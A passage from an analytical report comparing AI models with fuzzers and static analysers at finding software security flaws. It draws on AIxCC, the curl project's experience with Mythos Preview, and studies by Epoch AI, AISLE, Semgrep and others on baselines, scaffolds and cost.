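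Google Project Zero did not rule out that fuzzing could have found the flaw. It noted that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, the text-based language that SQLite accepts, because random changes usually make a valid command invalid. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as its agent at finding flaws. That was a fair judgement of 2024's models, but newer models are much better. The example still shows why researchers should check the harness before treating a program's long history of fuzzing as evidence.

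### When AI and fuzzers work together

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which Team Atlanta won, provides a larger comparison that includes many flaws in C. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and fix flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written for the competition.

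Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same flaws, using 16 cores for up to six hours per harness. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. This fits the view that Team Atlanta's Java test was especially hard on fuzzing. At five cents per CPU-hour, all three runs would have cost about $460. However, the researchers used only harnesses they knew led to a flaw, whereas the competing systems faced about 300 harnesses and didn't know which ones led to flaws.

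AI still made a clear difference. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the ordinary fuzzers had missed. Together they found 22 of the 29 missed flaws, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to the language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that gave the system a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look. The language models seem to have used this hint better than conventional fuzzers did. Two teams also used conventional fuzzers that can target changed code, but found no flaws in these tasks that the other teams had missed.

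The final scores are a poor measure of how much the AI contributed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explains most of the gap between teams. Building Wireshark used about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled some systems partway through the contest. Several systems therefore missed flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could find. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. It scored 70.1 points for discovering flaws, behind Team Atlanta's 79.6 but well ahead of every other team, including those that gave AI a much larger role.

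Sheng and colleagues later tested their system, FuzzingBrain V2, on the 40 C flaws from the final. It found 36. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, found 26 with the Opus 4.5 model, even though a person could guide it for up to two hours on each flaw. Sheng and colleagues didn't test an ordinary fuzzer, but the fuzzers that Zhang and colleagues ran had found 30 of the same 40. The two experiments used different budgets, so the totals are only roughly comparable. They suggest that FuzzingBrain V2 beat plain fuzzing by about six flaws, and that plain fuzzing did at least as well as the general coding agent.

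A total also doesn't show which flaws each method found. FuzzingBrain V2 found two flaws in C code that the ordinary fuzzers and every system in the competition had missed. Both required working through several encryption steps, which random mutation has almost no chance of doing. For those two flaws, the evidence that AI added something is much stronger than a difference of six would suggest.

Credit is even harder to divide within FuzzingBrain V2, which contains two fuzzers. One runs in the background and explores broadly, while the other tests inputs that AI agents have written for a particular suspected flaw. Sheng and colleagues record which fuzzer found each flaw and what happened when they removed one of the fuzzers.

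| | Background fuzzer | Targeted fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws credited to it in the full system | 21 | 15 |
| Flaws the system found without it | 35 | 19 |
| Flaws lost by removing it | 1 | 17 |

According to the record of finds, the background fuzzer found most of the flaws. Yet the system found only one fewer without it, because the targeted fuzzer could find nearly all the same flaws, though it took longer. Both rows are accurate, because the record shows which part found a flaw in practice, while the removal test shows whether the system could do without that part.

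Both parts combine AI and fuzzing. A language model writes some of the background fuzzer's starting inputs, and the targeted fuzzer mutates the agents' failed attempts. In Team Atlanta's Java test, seven flaws turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. For one of these, in Apache ZooKeeper, an agent produced a file that was almost right, and Jazzer's random changes then made it trigger the flaw. There is no sensible way to assign the model a percentage of that discovery.

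Evaluators can measure what AI adds without dividing credit between the model and the fuzzer, as long as they include a control arm that has fuzzers and every other conventional tool. A release announcement that a model found a flaw while using a fuzzer doesn't include that comparison.

### Making the comparison fair

Fuzzing researchers have argued for years about how to compare fuzzers fairly, because small choices in a test can change which fuzzer performs best. Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers and found problems with every experiment. They recommended repeating each run and using statistical tests, since two runs of the same fuzzer can give quite different results. They also recommended trying different starting inputs, running each test for at least 24 hours or justifying a shorter time, and measuring success on programs with known flaws.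 Schloegel and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, checked 150 later papers and found that many ignored this advice, especially on statistical tests.

Counting crashes instead of flaws would be badly misleading, since one AIxCC system submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Grouping similar crashes can also undercount flaws. Several systems treated five separate flaws in one function as duplicates because their crashes looked so similar. Starting inputs can matter just as much. Böhme and Falk discarded the sample files that came with many projects because fuzzers using those files stopped making progress almost immediately.

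A comparison between AI and fuzzing should also give both sides the same hints about where the flaw is and what type it is, and the same budget in money, since processor hours and tokens can't be compared directly. The people running the fuzzer need time to improve the harness and prepare good inputs, and that time should count towards the cost. They should be free to use other automated methods as well, such as white-box fuzzing, which Böhme and Cadar describe as using mathematical solvers to work out which inputs lead down each path through a program.

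Researchers could give the unpatched version of FFmpeg to fuzzing specialists who don't know about the flaw. A computing budget of $10,000, at five cents per CPU-hour, would buy about 200,000 CPU-hours. If the specialists found the flaw, the result would show roughly what finding it costs. If they didn't, it would rule out rates above about one find per 65,000 CPU-hours for the harness and inputs they had chosen. That would be much stronger evidence than five million visits to the code by tools not designed to look for the flaw.

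## Static analysis and code that has already been scanned

Static analysers can find some flaws that a fuzzer would miss no matter how long it ran, and many large projects already use several analysers. A fair baseline has to account for the flaws they would have reported and the work of separating them from false alarms.

### How a static analyser works

The simplest analysers search for suspicious text. Flawfinder, a free tool for C, flags calls to functions that programmers often misuse, whether or not a particular call is safe. More advanced analysers build a model of the program. CodeQL, developed by GitHub, turns the code into a database, which engineers search with queries that describe a type of flaw. The Clang Static Analyzer follows possible paths through the code, using symbols in place of real values, and checks whether any path can end in a dangerous state.

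Many rules track how data moves through a program. Suppose a shop's website lets customers download their invoices by file name. An analyser would check it roughly like this:

1. The rule lists sources, where untrusted data enters the program. Here the source is the customer's request.
2. The rule also lists sinks, the operations where bad data could do harm. Here the sink is the command that opens a file.
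3. The analyser follows the file name from the source through every assignment and function call.
4. If the name can reach the sink without passing a check that the rule recognises, the analyser reports a possible flaw.

The analyser's result depends on how well its rule describes the functions involved. If the shop's programmers wrote their own check and the rule doesn't include it, the analyser raises a false alarm. If the request arrives through a library that the rule doesn't list as a source, the analyser misses a real flaw.

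Large programs also have too many possible paths for a tool to follow exactly, so it has to approximate. An analyser that reports everything it can't prove safe will produce many false positives, and one that reports only definite flaws will miss others. Engineers can adjust this balance, and they can reduce both kinds of error by writing rules for their own project, but writing those rules takes time and skill.

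### Fuzzers and analysers on the same programs

Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, tested both kinds of tool on Magma, a collection of 112 known flaws that researchers had put back into newer versions of seven open-source C and C++ programs. They ran five static analysers and 13 fuzzers, with ten 48-hour trials for each fuzzer. At first they counted an analyser as having found a flaw if it reported a similar type of problem in the right function. By that count, fuzzers alone found 33 flaws, analysers alone found 30, both found 10, and neither found 39.

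Two of the researchers then read the 424 analyser reports on the affected functions to see whether each described the actual flaw well enough for a reviewer to recognise it. Only 35 did, and they covered 12 of the 112 flaws.

| Baseline | Flaws found, first count | Flaws found, after the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Best analyser (CodeQL) | 31 | 8 |
| All five analysers | 40 | 12 |
| Best fuzzer (AFL++) | 37 | 37 |
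| All 13 fuzzers | 43 | 43 |
| All the tools together | 73 | 43 to 55 |

The last figure is a range because it depends on how many of the 12 flaws the fuzzers had also found.

Suppose an AI model found all 112 flaws. It would seem to add 75 compared with AFL++ alone, but compared with all the tools together it would add 39 by the first count, or between 57 and 69 after the manual check. An evaluator who compares the model with only the best single tool may therefore credit it with flaws that another conventional tool would have caught.

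The variety of tools matters more than their number. Adding 12 more fuzzers to AFL++ found only six more flaws, because fuzzers tend to find the same ones. Analysers can find flaws that no fuzzer in the test could have triggered. For example, one flaw in PHP appears only on 32-bit machines, and the test used only 64-bit builds.

They did not tune either kind of tool to the individual programs. They switched on all the analysers' security checks but wrote no project-specific rules. They ran the fuzzers on preset configurations and excluded any that needed an expert to write a grammar. Specialists might have got better results from both kinds of tool. But Magma detects every flaw that a fuzzer triggers, which real sanitizers don't, so the fuzzers' figure of 43 is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use.

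Somebody also has to read the output. The five analysers produced 44,231 reports, and only 0.24% of CodeQL's matched a known flaw even by the first count. In the manual check, each researcher spent about 20 hours on 525 pairings of a report with a flaw, or a little over two minutes each. At that pace, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read every report, and longer without knowing where the flaws were. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would cost $170,000 for seven programs, whereas Hassler and colleagues put the cost of CodeQL's electricity at less than half a cent per flaw. Whether people can find a flaw with static analysis can therefore depend on how much they can spend on reading reports. An AI model that sorted these reports accurately would make a large practical difference even if it found nothing the analysers had missed.

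### AI detectors and conventional analysers

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four conventional analysers, including CodeQL, with five specialised AI detectors and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). It tested how many of 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java the tools could find, then examined their warnings on 24 active open-source projects and modules.

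The general agents found a larger share of the known flaws than the specialised detectors or the conventional analysers did. The AI methods also found more flaws that no other tool caught, although each kind of tool found some that the others missed. The flaws were already public, so the models may have been helped by seeing them in training.

The conventional tools were also at a disadvantage because they used their built-in descriptions of which functions handle untrusted data or do something dangerous, while most of the AI methods could work out such descriptions for each project. Li and colleagues found that precise descriptions of a project's own functions substantially improved detection, and a specialist could have written these for CodeQL. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AI outperforms analysers in their default configuration, but weaker evidence that it outperforms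 analysers an expert has tuned.

False alarms were a serious problem for both groups. Of 6,442 sampled warnings from the active projects, 5,896 were false, or about 92%. This total combines precise tools with noisy ones. For the most precise method, 9% of warnings were false in C and C++ and 32% in Java. Hassler and colleagues cite a survey in which developers expected fewer than 20% of an analyser's reports to be false. Codex, one of the tools tested, helped label the warnings. People checked samples of its labels, but a fully independent judge would have been better.

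AI detection could also be expensive and slow. The most expensive scan of a single project cost $1,248 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, and the slowest took more than three days with GPT-4. The $1,248 is far more than the cost of electricity to run CodeQL, but much less than the cost of paying someone to read thousands of false alarms. A fair cost comparison has to include both running the scan and reading its results.

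### curl before Mythos

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer library that Mythos Preview scanned in May 2026, had already done much of the work that these experiments left out. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, has described the results of each wave of tools on his blog. He doesn't sell a scanner, but the project works closely with AISLE, which does.

*A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) lists the conventional tools that curl ran continuously: the strictest compiler warnings, five static analysers including Coverity and CodeQL, and Google's OSS-Fuzz. The maintainers dealt with every warning. These tools, at least as the project had set them up, had therefore missed whatever an AI tool found afterwards.

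In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a genuine flaw in curl. Stenberg believes this was the first accurate security report the project had received from an AI tool. The next month, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had apparently found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from that list and judged the rest to be false positives or too minor to change. Rogers then sent two more lists and AISLE sent two shorter ones, bringing the total to more than 400.

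Stenberg thought one main reason for these results was that the AI tools read all of curl's source code without building it. Developers can build curl in a great many combinations for different operating systems and supporting libraries, and most conventional analysers examine only the combination they are run on. The AI tools could also detect code that contradicted its own comments or broke the rules of a network protocol. One of the bugs, a memory leak, had been visible in the source code for over a decade.

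Older tools may have been able to achieve some of this gain. Engineers could have built curl in dozens more configurations and run CodeQL on each, but nobody has tested how many of the AI tools' findings this would have caught, or how much it would have cost. Setting up older tools in advance to check code against a written protocol is much harder, because somebody first has to translate the protocol into rules.

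### What Mythos found

By May 2026, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these fixed confirmed security flaws, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it. Someone else ran the model on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results on 6 May.

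The results listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives, because the behaviour they described was already in curl's documentation. The fifth was a real bug but not a security problem. Mythos also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives, and it reported no memory errors.

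Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos had outdone the earlier AI tools, and concluded that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing". He added that curl was only one project and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. He was much more positive about AI in general, and wrote that AI analysers were "significantly better" than any traditional ones at finding security flaws. They were finding new examples of familiar mistakes, and he had not seen any of them report a new kind of flaw.

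### What other searches found

The scan did not find everything. On 24 June, the project released a version of curl that fixed 18 security flaws, a record at the time. curl's official records credit several of them to researchers at AISLE and Microsoft. At least nine of the flaws that Mythos did not report, including one from 2001, predate the scan, so they were most likely in the code it scanned. AISLE (2026) counts six of the 18 as its own and contrasts them with the one flaw Mythos found.

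This comparison is unfair to Mythos in one respect, because AISLE's staff had worked on curl for months, while Mythos had a single scan. AISLE also says Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research into curl, so the record partly reflects how many people were looking.

Anthropic's later searches found more flaws. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, although he thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult. The maintainers rated it high-severity, a rating they had given to only two other published flaws since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). In October, the project published a low-severity flaw that curl's records credit to "Luna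 with Claude" and Anthropic. It had been in the code since 2022, so the May scan had probably missed it. The later searches may have used a better model, a better scaffold or more computing time.

In November, OSS Scanner reported another 45 security flaws in curl. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) says the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. How good this result is depends on whether ordinary bugs count as false positives. About 91% of the reports pointed to a real problem, but only 11% described a security flaw. Part of that gap arose because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what they accept as a low-severity flaw. Anthropic's public accuracy figures measure something closer to the first percentage.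 The second matters more for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker can't do much with an ordinary bug.

By then, Stenberg and his colleagues had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, compared with the 188 that the project had published in its whole history up to May. He estimated that a language with built-in protection against memory errors would probably have prevented only 14 of them. Many of the other 67 were probably flaws of a kind that ordinary fuzzers don't detect. All of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI in some way.

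### Two readings of the curl result

These results could mean that Mythos added little. It had access to the full source code and found one minor flaw, while other people using AI found many more in nearly the same code within weeks. This is good evidence against the idea that Mythos could find almost anything that others had missed, but weaker evidence about how it compares with the other models, because the searches differed so much in time and human help.

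The other reading is that earlier AI tools had already found most of the bugs that conventional tools had missed. Stenberg made this point himself, noting that the first AI tools had more and easier bugs to find. According to SecurityWeek, AISLE was also not surprised that Mythos had found only one flaw.

The order in which tools scan a program can greatly affect how many flaws each one finds. Suppose conventional tools have left 60 flaws in a program, and two equally good AI tools can each find 50 of them, 45 of which are the same. The first tool to run finds 50. If the maintainers fix those before the second tool runs, it finds only five. The scores would be swapped if the tools ran in the opposite order.

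The second reading probably explains part of the result, but it can't explain all of it, because at least nine older flaws were still there after the scan. It is compatible with the first reading, and it also supports a claim about AI in general. Conventional tools had run on curl for years and the maintainers had dealt with their warnings, yet AI tools then led to hundreds of fixes. Skilled people directed much of that work and might have found some of the bugs by other means, but the gain over curl's existing tools is hard to dispute.

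If earlier tools had already removed the flaws that Mythos could have found, its low score doesn't show whether it was better or worse than those tools. The hundreds of earlier fixes aren't evidence of Mythos's ability either, because they came from other tools' work.

To measure what Mythos added, researchers would have to run it and the earlier AI tools on the same unscanned code, with the same budget and without sharing results. A project that nobody had yet scanned with AI would suit this test better than the August 2025 version of curl, for which the fixes are now public. The researchers should also have specialists tune several conventional tools for the project. Only the flaws that Mythos alone found would count as its contribution.

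## Separating the model from the system around it and the money spent

Epoch AI found that 21 notable software organisations added 142% more high and critical flaws to public records in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the launch of Mythos Preview, but people searching for flaws also had better scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools, divides the work and checks the results) and far more money to spend.

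A better model, a better scaffold or a larger budget can produce the same rise in success. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it runs, it has about a 10% chance of finding it in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. A model with a 10% chance per run gets to 65% in ten runs. Someone who knows only that the flaw was found can't tell whether the model was ten times as good or the budget ten times as large. A scaffold that points the model at the right file can have the same effect. Spending more on runs helps unless the model's chance per run is close to zero, so the claim that a flaw was out of reach for older models needs evidence that they would have kept failing however often they ran.

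### What the extra money could buy

Epoch AI doubts that the flaw count shows a better model, mainly because Project Glasswing's partners had up to $100 million in credits to spend. The full amount would pay for at least 5,000 searches the size of the one Carlini and colleagues ran on OpenBSD. The partners are unlikely to have spent it all by May, but even a small part of it would pay for many searches.

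Other models were in use during those months. OpenAI was investing in its own effort to find flaws, called Daybreak, and Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, credited its results to frontier models from both companies. A count of published flaws doesn't show how much each company's models contributed.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That alone could increase the number of published flaws. If a security team can check 50 reports a week and the share that are real rises from 20% to 80%, the team confirms 40 flaws a week instead of 10, even if the older model would eventually have reported all of them.

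### Anthropic's comparisons between its own models

Anthropic's own tests come closer to isolating the model. To find bugs, Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier searches. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and the scaffold then starts separate copies of the model on the most promising files.

In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts, while Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, so the same money might have paid for five times as many attempts with Opus 4.6, yielding about ten working exploits. For money alone to explain the gap, Mythos Preview would also have had to use about 18 times as many tokens per attempt. That is possible, because Anthropic didn't publish the token counts,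 but the model itself probably accounts for most of the difference.

Anthropic also runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and grades the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next).

| Severity of crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
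| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many minor crashes as the older models. Running Opus 4.6 five times on each entry point might have closed that gap for about the same price. Spending is less likely to explain the most severe results, those at tier 5. If an older model had the same chance of reaching tier 5 as Mythos Preview, about 10 in 7,000, the chance that it would never do so during the test would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

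These tests include no human exploit developers and no conventional tools, as the sceptics had complained. Fuzzers had already run on the projects, and the ten targets at tier 5 were fully patched, so earlier fuzzing had not led anyone to fix those flaws. But nobody gave a fuzzing team the same budget to find them. The results therefore show how far Anthropic's models had advanced, but not how far they had moved beyond people with good tools.

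### Epoch AI's estimate of the jump

To compare models from several companies, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A seven-month lead means that, at the earlier pace, a model this capable would have appeared around November 2026, with the interval running from July 2026 to May 2027. The lead was large for a single release, but it gave defenders only months to prepare.

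Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Glasswing partners received. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, with the best models already scoring so close to the maximum that a better model could score only slightly higher. The gap between the two models became clear on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

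The index doesn't remove the effect of money, because its benchmarks generally limit attempts, actions or tokens instead of cost. It also provides little information about how well models find flaws in source code. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for this when it did the analysis, so it used the count of published flaws.

### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, the company whose tools had already found flaws in curl, tried to show that discovering flaws didn't depend on Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. Each model was called once, without tools or any way to run the program.

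The main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave eight models the faulty function and told them what it did and which of its data came from the network. All eight flagged the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it required several steps of reasoning about how the code compares numbers. Only one of eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, and Kimi K2 worked out most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the code as secure. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, including one about the kind of behaviour to consider.

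After Fort published the results, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the fixed version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but they also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions in every run.

This greatly weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, since a program that always printed "vulnerable" would have scored the same. The models did better than such a program, because many described the actual mistake. But when shown the corrected code, most made up a reason why it was still unsafe.

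The problem extends beyond AISLE's examples. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested dozens of models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one fixed. A quarter of the models flagged both versions in more than 80% of pairs. For 37 of 61 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell the two versions apart.

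### Recognising a flaw and finding it

The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files. A model that is given the right function does not have to find it among them. It may also have been told which data an attacker controls, which it would otherwise have to work out by following the code through other files.

False alarms also matter far more in a large search than in a test on one faulty function, where a model that wrongly flags one file in 20 would look perfect. In a scan of the whole kernel, the same model would produce about 1,750 false alarms. The real flaw would be mixed in with them, and a reviewer who spent an hour on each would need most of a year to check them all.

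In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep measured part of this difference by testing five models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with eight runs for each model. When shown only the faulty FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the mechanism in all eight runs. When shown the whole file, GPT-5.4 did so in two runs. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven runs but never made it the main finding. None of the 80 whole-file runs on the two flaws gave a fully correct answer.

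Even the whole-file test was much easier than Anthropic's search, because somebody had already chosen the file. But eight runs are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw, because a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average has an 85% chance of failing all eight. Anthropic did a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over many files, and didn't publish in how many of them the model looked at the faulty code and missed the flaw.

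Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports better results than Semgrep got from two of the same models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. Both only partly reproduced the FFmpeg flaw. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc sells security services and knew which flaws it was trying to reproduce, but its results make it hard to attribute Semgrep's failures to the models' limits. The two tests used different prompts, scaffolds and numbers of attempts.

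### AISLE's reply and its record

AISLE answered the objection about isolated code with a scanner that reads every file. Fort describes its deliberately simple design in *System Over Model*. A cheap model writes a short briefing on each file, uses the briefing to look for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

Three models appear in both of AISLE's FreeBSD tests, so their results show roughly what the scanner changed. Each figure in the table is the number of correct answers in three runs.

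| Model | Faulty function, single call | Fixed function, single call | Faulty file, scanner | Fixed file, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With the scanner, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed the flaw more often, probably in part because they had to read a whole 1,653-line file. The scanner test was also more lenient about the fixed code, because a model passed if it didn't report this particular flaw, even if it reported others. Still, GPT-OSS-20b went from always wrong to always right on the fixed code without any change to the model, which suggests that repeated review can make up for some of a small model's poor judgement.

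Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and reported several bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. They also reported a 26-year-old memory error, which FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. Model use for the whole weekend, including the benchmarks and a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

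This is much better evidence than the test on isolated functions, since nobody told the model where to look. It shows that a very cheap model can find some real, unreported bugs in a large codebase, but not how many it misses. Fort gives no result for the harder OpenBSD flaw, and expects that the scanner would miss many of the flaws AISLE's main product has found. The $100 doesn't include the time people spent on review.

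AISLE's strongest evidence is that main product's record. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports more than 200 confirmed flaws. AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed in three releases. In the April 2026 release, Anthropic received credit for one flaw, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD, each company had three credits over the same period, and AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase flaw had been fixed. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) puts AISLE's total by July at 287 flaws in 78 projects.

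The maintainers' credits are strong evidence that AISLE finds real flaws in heavily tested software. But Fort also uses them to argue that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws, and they can't support that without figures for the effort each side put in. AISLE had worked on some of these projects since 2025, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Anthropic spent on OpenSSL. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's unpublished findings, as Fort acknowledges. AISLE's product relies on a range of models and its staff's expertise, so its record is little evidence of what a small model can do alone.

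Fort doesn't claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. In his first test, the small models reasoned sensibly about whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get round a practical obstacle. He didn't ask any of them to build a working attack. His position on discovery is also close to Epoch AI's.

AISLE's conclusion suits its business, since it can run its system on other companies' models. Fort is AISLE's founder and chief scientist. Semgrep's results also suit its business, since it sells conventional code scanners and found that models did better when such a scanner first picked out suspicious code.

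### What a better scaffold adds

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness on one real codebase, a service that passes requests to AI models. "Harness" here means the scaffold, or agent software, around the model, not the small program that a fuzzer needs. The service's flaws were not public at the time. After review, the researchers had 265 confirmed security flaws.

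They then changed the scaffold for four of the models. The simplest version used a minimal prompt to find security flaws in a file. The second added a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. The third also included a map of how the program's functions connect, built with the help of the static analyser CodeQL. The table gives the average number of confirmed flaws per run, with the cost of a run in brackets.

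| Model | Minimal prompt | Fuller prompt | Fuller prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 ($100) | 86.5 ($108) | 80 ($107) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6) | 91.5 ($20) | 87 ($5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13) | 71.5 ($71) | 42 ($24) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 ($0.12) | 21 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) |

GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many flaws as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the fuller prompt. The measured gap between the two models can therefore be large or small depending on a page of instructions. Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise that the weaker models gained most from the fuller prompt and map together, but adding the map to the fuller prompt helped only Gemma and lowered the number of flaws the other three models found.

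The scaffold's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of spending. GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many flaws with the fuller prompt, but each run cost over five times as much, and 28% of its reports were invalid, up from 13%. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a known flaw affects a particular project. In that test, moving GPT-5.4 mini from one agent program to another roughly quadrupled its token use but barely changed its results.

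Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each version only twice, and they warn that a model's total can shift by a third between runs. Their costs mix actual bills with estimates from list prices. The code was a web service in TypeScript, a language that rarely has the memory errors that dominated Anthropic's launch results. They tested neither Mythos Preview nor Astra, so the results can't show whether those models still benefit from a better scaffold.

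The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 flaws in two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one of the 24 combinations. If one model found a flaw and another didn't, it is therefore risky to conclude that the flaw is out of reach for other models. The second model might have found it on the next run, and a third might have found it on its first.

Team Atlanta's Java test used the same scaffold with different models. Fleischer and colleagues put the cost per flaw at $11 with the open-weight model GLM-5 and at $66 to $74 with the leading models. Most of the gain over plain fuzzing came from having any capable model in the system, and the more expensive models added a smaller but substantial gain.

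### Comparisons at equal cost

The security company XBOW ran Mythos Preview and other models in its own scaffold, on web applications with known flaws. Ziegler (2026), *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. Mythos Preview was also the most accurate for a given number of tokens, but it was no longer the best when XBOW adjusted for estimated running cost. SecurityWeek reports the order on a fixed budget as GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, then Opus 4.6.

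So the same tests support opposite conclusions depending on whether the budget is in tokens or dollars. Ziegler thinks a security team with a fixed amount to spend may do better with several attempts by a cheaper model. The comparison by tokens is more informative for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do when cost doesn't matter, as it might not for a state. XBOW sells the scaffold, estimated the costs itself, and used a price for Mythos Preview that few customers could yet pay.

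In a similar comparison of cheap models, Simecek and colleagues at AISLE gave ten models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE had found. The best single model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 in four passes for $128. Twelve passes split among three cheaper models found 70 for $66. Using different models helped more than extra passes by one model because the models missed different flaws. Success also depended heavily on the programming language. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of most of the software in Anthropic's launch results.

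*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a narrower task, in which models checked a list of possible flaws in the image library Pillow. Ten runs of the small model GPT-5 mini covered 97% to 99% of what each stronger model found. Those ten runs cost about $1,610 in total, compared with $869 for one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of the stronger models. The paper nevertheless concludes that several cheap runs are better value than one expensive run. It also cautions that this isn't a like-for-like test of how many flaws each model can find.

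These results indicate that spending on repeated runs and a mix of models can make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage, at least once someone has picked the files or listed the suspects. They leave the 2026 surge partly unexplained. None of the tests gave Mythos Preview and its predecessors the same budget to search the same unscanned code, and none included people working without AI.

### How far open-weight models trail

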